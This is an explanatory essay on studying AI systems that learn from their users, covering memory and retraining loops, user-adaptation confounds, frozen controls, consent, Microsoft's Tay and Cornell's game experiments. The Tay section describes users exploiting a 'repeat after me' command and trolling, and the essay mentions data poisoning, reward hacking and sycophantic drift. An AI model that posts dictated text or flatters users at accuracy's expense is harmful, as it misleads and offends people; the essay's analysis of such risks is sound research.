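# Experiments on deployed AI systems that learn from their users

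## What changes when a deployed system learns from its users

A deployed learning system is an AI system in real use whose later behaviour depends on what earlier users did with it. With most AI products, a developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, and the millionth user gets the same model as the first. Dong, Ye and colleagues describe this as the prevailing approach in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), and object that it discards everything a model encounters in use. Some developers now keep that experience by retraining a model on its users' reactions or attaching a store of notes about past conversations.

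A system that learns from its users is harder to study than a fixed one. Someone who tests a fixed model in January can repeat the test in June and expect much the same result. A learning system and its users may both have changed by June, and each may have changed the other. Researchers have to work out what the system learned, what caused the change and whom it affected.

### Where the change sits

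A language model turns input into output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. When a developer retrains a model on users' reactions, what the model learns is stored in the weights. Developers save versions of the weights as checkpoints and usually release a new checkpoint to all users, including new users and those who never gave feedback. What the model learned lasts until further training overwrites it or the developer restores an older checkpoint.

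Users don't have to share the same weights, though. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models of the kind that run on a phone or laptop. The main model stays fixed, while a small set of added weights, called an adapter, is trained each night on the day's work for one user. What the adapter learns doesn't affect other users. It also fades, because each night's training replays only the 150 most recent examples.

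A system can also change while its weights stay the same. Software around the model saves notes or builds a searchable index of old conversations and files, and later adds the relevant pieces to the model's input. ChatGPT, which works this way, keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, while details drawn from past chats can change over time. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it.

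Each of these memories belongs to one account, so it normally affects only one person. But designers can choose to share memories across users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents one such design for AI agents, which keeps reusable experience separate from personal preferences, and calls for consent and safeguards before deployment. Sharing can also happen by accident. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between users to a search over pooled memories, which returned one person's entries to another.

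The shortest-lived change happens inside a single conversation. For example, a user complains that an answer ignored the requested format, and the next answer follows it because the complaint is now part of the text the model reads. The change disappears when the conversation ends and doesn't affect other users.

Lessons can move between these places. Dong and colleagues had models play text games and collect written notes on what worked. Performance levelled off as the notes filled the available input, so the researchers trained the models to act the same way without the notes. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting allows OpenAI to use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. A remark made in one conversation could therefore be saved in ChatGPT's memory for that user and later influence its replies to other people.

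A rough test can help locate a change in behaviour. If the behaviour disappears in a new conversation, the change was confined to the earlier conversation. If it persists in new conversations but doesn't appear in someone else's account, the change is probably in the saved memory. If it appears in a fresh account, the change is probably in the weights, unless users share a memory or the developer has changed something else, such as the standing instructions.

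### One round of learning

A round is one cycle of deploying a system, collecting its interactions and retraining it on them. The rounds in Suhr and Artzi's *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) are simple enough to follow step by step. They use a game in which a person and an AI agent collect matching sets of cards in a 3D world. The person types instructions and the agent carries them out.

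The researchers first deploy the current policy, the rule (here a neural network) that chooses the agent's next action. While the agent moves, the player can press a positive or negative button at any moment, and the game records each action and press with its time.

Next the presses have to become a reward, the number that training tries to raise. A positive press counts +1 and a negative one −1. People need a moment to react, so the calculation moves every press back by 0.2 seconds. The reward for action *i* is then

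*r*ᵢ = sign(Σ *f*ⱼ), summed over the presses *j* for which *t*ᵢ < *s*ⱼ − 0.2 ≤ *t*ᵢ₊₁

where *f*ⱼ is the value of a press, *s*ⱼ its time and *t*ᵢ the time of the action. Two positive presses and one negative press after a left turn give that turn a reward of +1. If the presses cancel out, or there are none, the action gets no reward. Only about 63% of actions received feedback, so the researchers let an unrewarded action take the reward of a later one, up to eight actions ahead. That raised the share to 82%, with about 7% of rewards wrong in either case.

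The researchers then train a new policy on all the data collected so far, making positively rewarded actions more likely and negatively rewarded ones less likely. They put the new policy into the game for the next round.

Cursor, which sells a code editor with its own coding model, Composer, runs the same loop commercially and much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from customers' use, converts their reactions into reward, updates the model's weights, tests the result and ships it if nothing important has got worse.

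Redeploying the model becomes part of training it. The usual calculation for improving a policy assumes that the recorded actions came from that same policy. After an update they come from the old one, so the next training step needs new data from users. Cursor gives this as its reason for releasing each new version of Tab, its model for code suggestions, to users before taking the next training step.

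The buttons in the card game collect explicit feedback, which the user gives on purpose. Cursor relies on implicit feedback, which the developer infers from behaviour, such as whether an edit stays in the customer's code. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A separate model reads the user's next message, which may be explicit ("that worked") or implicit (asking for the same thing again), and votes +1, −1 or 0 on the previous reply. Implicit feedback is plentiful but easy to misread. The first program that Kongsilp built to read reactions mistook "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise, although the attempt had failed.

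It's possible to do without a separate score. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's follow-up message and ask how likely each word of its original reply looks in hindsight. The training signal for a word is

log [ P(word given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(word given the conversation alone) ]

In one example, a user wants a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. Given that objection, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so they receive a negative training signal and become rarer.

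Each of these methods trains a system to raise a number that stands in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising that number in a way its designers did not want.

### Three questions that get mixed up

If users succeed more often after ten weeks, one can't tell from the success rate alone how the system changed, how its users changed, or what effect the system had on its users.

Suppose an assistant handles 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. In week 1, the two kinds are equally common. By week 10, users have learned to do most of the hard jobs themselves.

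| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, original model | 50, at 90% | 50, at 40% | 65% |
| Week 10, same model | 80, at 90% | 20, at 40% | 80% |
| Week 10, a retrained model that got worse | 80, at 88% | 20, at 35% | 77.4% |

The rate rises by 15 points even though the model never changed. In the last row, retraining has made the model worse on both kinds of request, yet the developer still sees a gain of more than 12 points. Suhr and Artzi's players drifted in a similar direction, giving fewer of the instructions that involved several cards.

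This is user adaptation, a change in how people use a system that can look like improvement in the system. People also change how they phrase requests, and Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, which was the older DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3. Software rewrites people's prompts for DALL-E 3 by default, and the researchers suppressed most of this rewriting in one version. People using that version scored 0.0164 higher on similarity to the target than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through the same version of DALL-E 3, and the better model raised their scores by 0.0084. The remaining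 0.0079, nearly half of the total, came from the different prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3. Those newer prompts brought no detectable benefit when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2.

Replaying old prompts works when each prompt stood alone. In a conversation, the user's second message responds to the system's first reply, so it may make no sense after a different reply.

The system's effect on its users is separate from changes in the model or in people's skill at using it. A chatbot might drift into sycophancy, agreeing with people or flattering them at the expense of accuracy, and get more approval while giving worse advice. Its users could be worse off even if they had become very skilled at using it. To find out whether they are, researchers have to measure something about the people themselves, such as their well-being or the quality of their decisions, and compare them with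 similar people who used another version or none.

### What counts as a comparison

Comparing people who happen to use a feature with people who don't can be misleading. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who see more crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users see more crashes and are also less likely to cancel, not because crashes make customers loyal.

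Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets which version. Keen or skilled users are then no more likely to land in one group than in the other, and with enough people the groups are alike on average. The comparison group, or control, gets the existing version or no treatment. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares outcomes, usually by subtracting the control group's average from the other group's. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise running both versions at the same time, with a fixed share of users in each, because many outside influences vary with time.

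A before-and-after comparison combines the effects of everything that changed in between. Between January and June, the developer has retrained the model, users have learned its quirks and brought it different tasks, and some dissatisfied users have left, which removes their low ratings from the June average. The two averages alone can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the difference, and more months of data don't help if the changes keep happening together.

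A frozen control can separate some of them. The developer keeps an early checkpoint unchanged, deploys it beside the current one, and randomly assigns users to one or the other. In week 10 of the example above, the frozen model would score 80% and the retrained one 77.4%. Retraining would have lowered the score by 2.6 points, and changes in the users would account for the rise from 65% to 80%. Suhr and Artzi ran such a test after their last round and attributed roughly a fifth of the improvement to user adaptation.

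The DALL-E results suggest a weakness in the method. People who have used the current version for months have formed habits that suit it, and the old version may do badly with them partly because of those habits. Keeping one group on the frozen version from the beginning avoids this problem, but that group may have to use a worse product for months.

Ordinary A/B tests are also harder to interpret when the product learns from its users. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running a test for at least a week. If a new checkpoint is deployed every five hours, a week-long test could cover more than thirty models, so it would evaluate the retraining procedure rather than any one model. The groups in a test must also not affect each other, and this condition fails if both groups' reactions train the same model, a problem called interference.

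### Poisoned data and informed consent

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. With a fixed model, the attacker has to reach the data before release. A deployed system that keeps learning takes data from anyone who uses it, so an attacker may need only an ordinary account. The attacker can supply false statements or approve of bad answers.

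Informed consent is agreement that a person gives after learning what a study involves, with a real option to refuse or leave. The US federal rule on research with human subjects (available in the eCFR) requires researchers to explain the study's purpose, procedures, expected duration and foreseeable risks. They must also tell people that taking part is voluntary and that they can stop without penalty. A review board may waive consent if the study meets several conditions, including that it poses minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.

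When a system learns from its users, someone who quits a study may be able to delete a saved memory, but any changes their reactions made to the model's weights remain. Those changes continue to affect other people, who may not know there was a study.

### What to ask of each case

- **Who took part?** Paid players, volunteers and customers have different reasons to give honest feedback, and some have reasons to give false feedback. It also matters who dropped out.
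- **What did they know?** They may have agreed to a study without knowing which version they had. Jahani and colleagues' participants gave informed consent but did not know that software might rewrite their prompts before the image model received them.
- **What did the researchers or the company vary?** A new checkpoint, a new memory feature and a new screen design, all released in the same week, can't be told apart afterwards.
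- **What did they record?** Button presses, inferences from behaviour, independent judgements of the work and measurements of the people support different conclusions.
- **What did they compare it with?** The answer may be a frozen control, another randomly assigned version, the same system a month earlier, or nothing.
- **Who else could the change reach?** That depends first on where the system stored it.

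## Tay on Twitter, 2016: public exposure without a comparison

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Within a day it had posted praise of Hitler, denials of the Holocaust and insults against particular women, and Microsoft had taken it offline. It's unclear whether users taught Tay anything, because Microsoft never published the records that would show this, but Tay has become the usual example of an AI system that users taught to be racist.

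### The aim and the tests before launch

According to a copy of Tay's "about" page on Product Hunt, the bot was built for research on "conversational understanding" and aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds in the US. The page said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. When BuzzFeed News asked how, Kati London, who led the bot's development, would say only that this was part of the "special sauce".

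Microsoft built Tay from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. TechRadar's *We played 'Would You Rather' with Tay, Microsoft's AI chat bot* reported that the bot also stored details about each user, such as a nickname, favourite food, zip code and relationship status.

Microsoft had released another chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, report that Tay used XiaoIce's technology, which stores past conversations, searches them for similar exchanges and ranks the possible answers. If Tay added new conversations to that store, one user's remark could appear in a reply to another.

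*Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a post by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, put the XiaoIce chatbot's audience at 40 million people. Lee wrote that this success led the company to wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture. Before releasing Tay, Microsoft ran user studies with "diverse user groups", added filters and stress-tested the bot "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Lee didn't say how many people took part or whether anyone had tried to make the bot misbehave.

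### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay appeared on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. These users baited the bot for hours, mostly at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions for doing this on the board.

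Tay signed off just after midnight, about 16 hours after its first message. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported more than 96,000 tweets. Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 as of the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted many of the offensive tweets. By either count, Tay averaged roughly 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared.

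Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson then told the news agency AFP about a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Lee apologised and wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He called this a critical oversight, but The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he didn't specify what Microsoft had overlooked.

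Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online for a short time on 30 March during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers before its account went private.

### What kind of experiment it was

A spokesperson quoted in AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical". If it was an experiment, it had only one group. Microsoft released one version to everyone, and nobody outside the company has seen results from any other version running that day.

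XiaoIce can't serve as the missing comparison for Tay. Neff and Nagy contrast Tay with the better-behaved XiaoIce and describe the code as functionally similar. But the two bots also differed in language, users and how public their conversations were, and XiaoIce had already been running for two years when Tay launched. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) adds that China restricts speech more heavily. Any of these differences could explain some of the contrast.

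Comparing Tay's behavior in the morning and evening doesn't work either, because Microsoft's staff may have changed the bot in between. The Washington Post pointed to Tay's replies about Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video game world. Tay seemed to tell one user that it supported Gamergate, but later sent several people almost identical messages condemning it. The Post took this as a sign that the team had stepped in, while Thomas took the condemnations as evidence of a built-in rule. Either way, we can't tell from these replies what Tay had learned from users.

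### Did Tay learn or repeat?

Users dictated at least some of the offensive posts. A user would tell Tay to repeat something, and once the bot agreed, the user would type a slogan, which Tay posted under its own name. The user could then share a screenshot of that post alone, which made the slogan look as if Tay had generated it. Earlier bots had repeated users' text for years without learning from it. Fortune (2016) compared Tay with SmarterChild, a much earlier chatbot that also repeated users' statements, and Thomas found a "repeat after me" rule in an older bot called ALICE.

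Sources differ on how many of the posts came about this way. The blogger Davi Ottenheimer wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He published only a small sample, which he described as non-random, so readers can't check the proportion. After its search, The Verge attributed "many" of the nastiest tweets to dictation. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* attributed "some - but not all" of the posts to it. Thomas found that hours of baiting had done little harm before somebody discovered the command, which also suggests dictation.

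Other posts look like replies to whatever the user had just written. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. CNN reported that people had found ways to trick the bot into agreeing with hateful statements. A chatbot that tends to go along with its user will do this as readily at launch as later. It will also contradict itself, as Tay did. The Verge found one reply that called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a hero and another that denied she was a woman. Users had dictated neither reply. But a bot that had picked up phrases from both sides of an argument would also contradict itself.

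Another possibility is that Tay already contained the offensive material at launch. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity traced one apparently witty reply to a tweet from a month earlier and argued that most of the replies that drew attention were close copies of old tweets. If so, Tay may not have learned from its users at all. However, Smerity shows only that one match and had to guess how the bot worked.

Outsiders can tell little about why Tay wrote even its most discussed unprompted tweet. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and confirmed that nobody had used the repeat command. He thought the software had clumsily assembled the sentence from a large body of text. That text could have been Microsoft's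 original data or something users had typed the same day.

That leaves lasting learning, where abuse from some users changes what the bot later tells others. PromptRiskDB reproduces an unhedged account of this from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to that account, attackers used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset, and the bot then produced the same kind of language unprompted with innocent users. The writer Paul Ford gave a similar account on Ftrain, in which Tay copied pieces of input into a database of stock phrases and later repeated them to other people.

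This is plausible, since it fits what Neff and Nagy report about XiaoIce's design, and Microsoft had advertised that Tay would learn. But neither account gives an example of a phrase from one user appearing in a later reply to someone else. The first version of Thomas's post also claimed that Tay could reuse text dictated to it, but he withdrew the claim after looking for a case and finding none. That is only weak evidence against learning, because he could search only public posts and Microsoft had been deleting the worst of them. Tay may also have learned about each user separately, through the notes it kept on them, in which case it would have repeated a troll's remarks only to that troll.

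### The records that would have settled it

Developers can learn a lot about why a chatbot's behavior changed from its logs alone. Thomas quotes one whose chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after activation. The developer read the logs and traced the remarks to one particularly vitriolic user.

A useful log for Tay would have linked each post to the conversation before it, the part of the software that produced it (a fixed rule, a search of stored text or a trained model) and any stored text it drew on, with that text's date and author. Microsoft could then have counted the dictated posts exactly. Logs are less helpful when a neural network composed the reply, because the reply may have no single source.

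Microsoft could have accounted for that case with a frozen control, a copy of Tay saved at launch. The copy would have received every message the public bot received, along with the earlier part of each conversation, but it wouldn't have needed to post anything. Because a chatbot's replies can vary by chance, researchers would have compared the two versions' rates of offensive answers rather than single replies. They would also have had to apply any staff edits to both versions.

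Finally, the comparison would need a second copy of Tay that keeps learning, but only from invited users whom Microsoft had reason to trust, and that has its own storage. When the day ended, researchers would give this copy the same messages. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Source of the offensive posts | What the log shows | Frozen copy, given the same messages | Shielded copy, given the same messages |
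|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat command | The same text in the user's request | Repeats it too | Repeats it too |
| Current conversation | Leading questions or cues in that conversation | Offends about as often | Offends about as often |
| Data from before launch | Stored text older than 23 March | Offends about as often | Offends about as often |
| Lasting learning from hostile users | Text from another user's earlier messages | Offends less often | Offends less often |

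The shielded copy would be most informative if it turned out worse than the frozen one. That would mean friendly conversation alone can make the bot worse, so blocking trolls, as later projects tried to do, wouldn't fix the problem.

Each explanation also calls for a different repair. If users dictated the posts, Microsoft could delete one rule and leave the rest of Tay alone. If the original data was at fault, the launch version would have the same problem. If Tay had learned from its attackers, restoring the launch version would fix the problem only until the next attack.

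### Did Twitter teach Tay racism?

Popular accounts say that Tay learned from its users. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) describes a bot that at first repeated what trolls told it and soon "learned" to offend without goading. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) concluded that Tay had shown "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could learn something. Even Neff and Nagy write that Tay's learning algorithms "replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter very quickly". Their data can't support this claim, because they analysed 1,000 tweets to find out how people perceived the bot. They state that explaining why Tay became antisocial was not their goal.

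The public evidence shows that users got Tay to publish racist text, often by dictating it and sometimes by steering the conversation towards it. It doesn't show that they taught Tay racism. That would require a clear case of the behaviour continuing after the conversation and reaching people who hadn't asked for it, and nobody has published one. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* was more careful than most coverage at the time and reported that it was unclear how much Tay had learned.

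Ottenheimer overstates the opposite case when he writes that the abuse had nothing to do with learning. He cites Thomas's analysis as proof, but Thomas warned that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong. Data poisoning is a real risk for systems that learn from the public, but Tay isn't good evidence of it.

### The case for public release

Lee defended the release by arguing that developers can't predict every misuse and have to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". This seems at least partly right. Microsoft's own tests had missed the problem, and strangers found the repeat command within six hours of the first 4chan thread. There were many of them, and they had an audience for every success. People invited by a company to enjoy a chatbot have little reason to spend hours trying to make it praise Hitler.

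But Microsoft may not have needed this much exposure to find this fault. The command was an old trick, and a few testers told to embarrass the company might well have tried it. A reader commenting on *TayTweets with Trolls*, a Harvard student essay about the case, suggests letting would-be saboteurs test a version that doesn't post its conversations publicly. This might have turned up fewer faults, because the trolls would have had less motive, but it would have spared people like Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate. Quinn hadn't agreed to take part in any experiment, and Tay insulted her when another user prompted it.

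## Cornell's game experiments: informed, paid participants over many rounds

Yoav Artzi's research group at Cornell University ran three experiments, published between 2021 and 2024, that included both interaction logs and a comparison with an unchanged copy of the system. Microsoft published neither for Tay. The researchers paid people to play a cooperative game with an AI partner, retrained the partner on the recorded games and gave the new version to the players, repeating this for up to 14 rounds. At the end of each experiment, they also brought back the first version to find out how much of the improvement came from the players and how much from the model.

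The models are long obsolete. The method isn't, and many later studies of learning from users lack part of it.

### Two games

Suhr and Artzi used CerealBar, a 3D game in which two players collect cards together. They earn a point for each set of three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number. One player, the leader, sees the whole map, plans the next set and types instructions. The other, the follower, sees only what is ahead and doesn't know the plan. The pair scores well only if the instructions are clear and the follower carries them out correctly.

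In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) made the machine the leader and a person the follower. A fixed program chose the cards and the routes, and a language model learned to write instructions for the follower's part. The person moved according to their understanding of the instruction, then looked at a map of their path and answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they had followed every part of the instruction and found it correct, and whether the instruction was grammatical.

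The researchers turned each walk into training examples. If the person answered yes to both questions and had followed the plan, the instruction became a positive example for that plan. If the person answered yes to both but had ended up somewhere else, the researchers paired the instruction with the path the person actually took, since it apparently described that path well. If the person answered no to either question, the instruction became a negative example for the original plan.

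Suhr and Artzi swapped the roles so that a person led and the agent followed. The leader rewarded or criticised the agent with the two buttons, and could also "reboot" it when an instruction was going badly wrong. A reboot stopped the agent, cleared any waiting instructions and counted as a press of the negative button.

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) built a different game, MultiRef, for *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. A person and a model see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract silhouettes, in different orders. Three to five are targets, and only the person knows which. The person describes the targets in typed messages, and the model selects or deselects images. They win if the model has selected all the targets and nothing else within ten messages. There are 582 possible sets of targets, and the same silhouette can look like a bat to one player and a lowercase *w* to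 another, so players spend many of their messages correcting mistakes.

Those corrections were the training signal. MultiRef has no feedback buttons. After each round, a copy of the original model with no training on the game read the transcripts and labelled each action positive or negative according to what the player wrote next. Some versions also had a neutral label. A reply such as "no that is a bird, try again" is easy to classify even for a model that can't identify which silhouette looks like a rabbit. Players had actually been dissatisfied with less than 10% of the actions labelled positive. The labelling model missed approval more often, for example when a satisfied player moved on to the next target. Missed approval accounted for about 15% of all labels.

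### Who played, and what they knew

All three studies recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and required them to pass a quiz after a tutorial. Suhr and Artzi qualified 108 workers and Chen and colleagues qualified 33, all living in places where most people speak English. Both studies also required a record of approved work on the site.

Suhr and Artzi told players that the follower was automated, not another worker. The players also knew that their instructions and button presses would train later versions. Chen and colleagues required players to accept a consent form that covered the risks of taking part, the encryption of worker IDs and the publication of the data. An ethics board exempted both studies from review.

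The researchers didn't tell players in the CerealBar studies which version of the model they had. In a follow-up comparison of training methods, Suhr and Artzi discarded all the negative feedback for one version, and didn't tell the leaders that some of their criticism would have no effect.

Unlike the people who baited Tay, these players had a financial reason to help the model improve. Suhr and Artzi paid a bonus for every point, and workers earned $21.85 an hour on average. Those who gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions could join an expert group with bonuses about 50% higher. In MultiRef, estimated pay rose from about $13 an hour to nearly $23 as the model improved and pairs won more of their games. Players could therefore earn more by giving honest feedback that made the model a better partner.

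### What the researchers recorded

Suhr and Artzi stored each instruction, the agent's view of the landscape at every step, and each action and button press with its time. The times determine which action a press rewards. Suppose the agent starts to turn left at 10.0 seconds and starts to walk at 10.7. A press at 10.8 seconds comes during the walk, but subtracting 0.2 seconds for reaction time moves it to 10.6, so it rewards the turn.

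Kojima and colleagues kept the starting state of the game, the plan, the instruction, the person's path and the two answers. Chen and colleagues stored four things for every action:

- the images and the conversation so far
- the action itself
- the probability that the model gave to that action when it chose it
- everything that happened in the game afterwards.

An ordinary product log would probably include everything on that list except the probability, which researchers need to reuse data from older versions. If nobody saved it, they can recover it only by rerunning the old checkpoint.

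### Learning from old data

Because Suhr and Artzi retrained their agent on the data from every round so far, most of that data eventually described the behaviour of earlier agents. They handled this by giving each recorded action a weight. For an action with reward *r*, training moves the model's weights in proportion to

*c* × *r* × ∇ log *p*, with *c* = min(1, *p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the model now in training gives to the action, *q* is the probability that the old agent gave it, and ∇ log *p* is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A negative reward reverses the direction.

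If the old agent had a 50% chance of turning left in some situation and the new one has a 10% chance, *c* is 0.2 and the example counts for a fifth of its normal weight, because the new agent seldom takes that action. If the new agent has an 80% chance of turning left, the ratio is 1.6 and the cap reduces it to 1. The cap keeps the agent from fitting too closely to actions players have already praised. The researchers trained the first agent on examples from games between two people, and these examples always have a *c* and an *r* of 1.

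The factor *c* also solves a problem with negative feedback. The slope of log *p* is the slope of *p* divided by *p*, so it becomes very large as *p* approaches zero. Uncorrected, training would push ever harder against an action the agent had already almost stopped taking. Multiplying by *p*/*q* cancels the small *p* and leaves the slope of *p* divided by *q*, which stays manageable. Kojima and colleagues used the same ratio for their negative examples. They found the system "largely unusable" without it and never gave that version to players.

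### Eleven rounds of CerealBar

Suhr and Artzi's main experiment ran for 11 rounds, included 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost $15,944.45. The agent carried out 66.7% of instructions correctly in the first round and 82.1% in the last. Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds.

The researchers had no automatic way to measure this, because only the player knew what an instruction was supposed to mean. Instead, they paid expert players seven cents at a time to grade a random sample of 800 instructions per round. The grader read the instruction, watched a replay of what the agent did and decided whether it was correct. The sample included only instructions that the agent had finished, which would have flattered an agent that players often rebooted. So the researchers counted every reboot as a failure:

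accuracy = (share of graded instructions that were correct) × (finished instructions ÷ finished and rebooted instructions)

If graders approve 80% of the finished instructions and players reboot 15% of all instructions, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. Three people independently graded about a fifth of the sample and failed to reach a consensus on only 3.6% of those instructions.

Grading afterwards costs much more than counting players' feedback button presses, but it gives a measure that the agent hasn't trained on. It isn't fully independent, since the graders also played the game and probably read instructions much as the other players did. The share of actions that received positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, and negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%, but training was designed to produce this change, and players may also have become more lenient or asked for easier things.

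Grading also can't correct for the instructions becoming easier. Instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% of the total to 3.7%, while those that named a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. An agent that had learned nothing would probably have done slightly better because of this change.

### The frozen control

After the last round, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents at the same time and assigned them to games at random. Players weren't told which agent they had. This test added 571 games and 7,784 instructions, and graders judged a sample of 400 instructions.

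The first agent, which had scored 66.7% at the start, now scored 70.4%. Its weights hadn't changed, so the researchers attributed the difference to the players. The last agent scored 83.6% with the same players in the same period. The calculation is then

- change in the players: 70.4 − 66.7 = 3.7 points
- change in the agent: 83.6 − 70.4 = 13.2 points
- total: 83.6 − 66.7 = 16.9 points.

User adaptation accounts for 3.7 of the 16.9 points, or about 22%. The remaining 13.2 points are the better estimate of what the agent learned. The paper's headline improvement of 15.4 points is the difference between the first and last regular rounds and still includes some adaptation.

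By a rough calculation, chance alone could shift the difference between two samples of this size by four or five points in either direction. The 3.7-point difference could therefore reflect no adaptation, or about twice as much as the researchers estimated. The 13.2-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

Running both agents at the same time matters because an agent's score can change even when its weights stay the same. The last agent scored 82.1% in its regular round and 83.6% in the final test. If the researchers had tested the two agents in different weeks, any such shift would have skewed the comparison.

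Blinding, which means not telling people which version they have, is meant to keep their expectations from affecting how they play. A leader who knew that the follower was the old version might give it simpler instructions or reboot it sooner. But blinding is imperfect, because someone who has played dozens of games can probably recognise an agent that gets three instructions in ten wrong.

### The same test in the other two studies

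Kojima and colleagues ran 14 rounds with 1,445 games, at a cost of $2,895. They measured whether the person visited the cards in the machine's plan, which a program can check without graders. The completion rate rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. In the final round, each game used one of three models at random. People completed 45.1% of tasks with the first model, practically the same as at the start, so there was no sign that users adapting to the system had raised the rate.

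The third model in that test was a control for training length. The researchers had trained every model for a fixed number of passes through its data, so later models, which had more data, also went through many more training steps. They trained the control on the original data alone, with as many steps as the last model, and it reached 49.6%. Longer training might explain about 4.5 points of the improvement, leaving nearly 30 points for what the model learned from the players.

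MultiRef gave the largest gain. Chen and colleagues collected 7,230 games in four weeks for $11,180. Their best version won 31% of its games at first and 82% after six rounds. When they brought the first model back in the last round, it won 33%.

| | Kojima and colleagues | Suhr and Artzi | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Writes instructions | Follows instructions | Picks out images |
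| What the score counts | Tasks completed as planned | Instructions carried out correctly | Games won |
| First model at the start | 44.8% | 66.7% | 31.4% |
| First model at the end | 45.1% | 70.4% | 33.0% |
| Last model at the end | 79.4% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Gain from the players | 0.3 points | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Gain from the model | 34.3 points | 13.2 points | 48.9 points |

Chen and colleagues also showed how concurrent testing can catch a model that is getting worse. They ran six versions side by side for three rounds on the same set of games. The versions differed in their training method or in how feedback was labelled. One version fell from 52.0% to 46.9% in the third round. It had earlier begun to produce nonsense commands, and a quick repair stopped them but did not restore its quality. The other five improved in that round, so the players and games were unlikely to be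 the cause.

Winning the game was easier for the model than understanding each message. Chen and colleagues had annotators read the messages from about 1,000 turns per round and choose the images they would have selected. The annotators saw the model's choice only afterwards, so it couldn't influence theirs. The best version's actions matched the annotators' exactly 31% of the time at first and 52% at the end, compared with 79% for human listeners. The model could still win 82% of its games because players noticed and corrected its mistakes.

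### The missing comparison

The frozen control has a gap because Suhr and Artzi compared two models and two levels of player experience but measured only three of the four combinations.

| | Players at the start | Players at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Last agent | Not measured | 83.6% |

The 3.7 points measure how much the players' experience helped with the *first* agent. It may have helped more with the last one, because the players had just spent weeks learning that agent's habits. If so, some of the 13.2 points credited to the agent came from the players' knowledge of how to use it.

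The DALL-E experiment by Jahani and colleagues suggests that this can make a big difference. A frozen control would have shown almost no user adaptation in their data, because the prompts people wrote for the newer image model helped only on that model.

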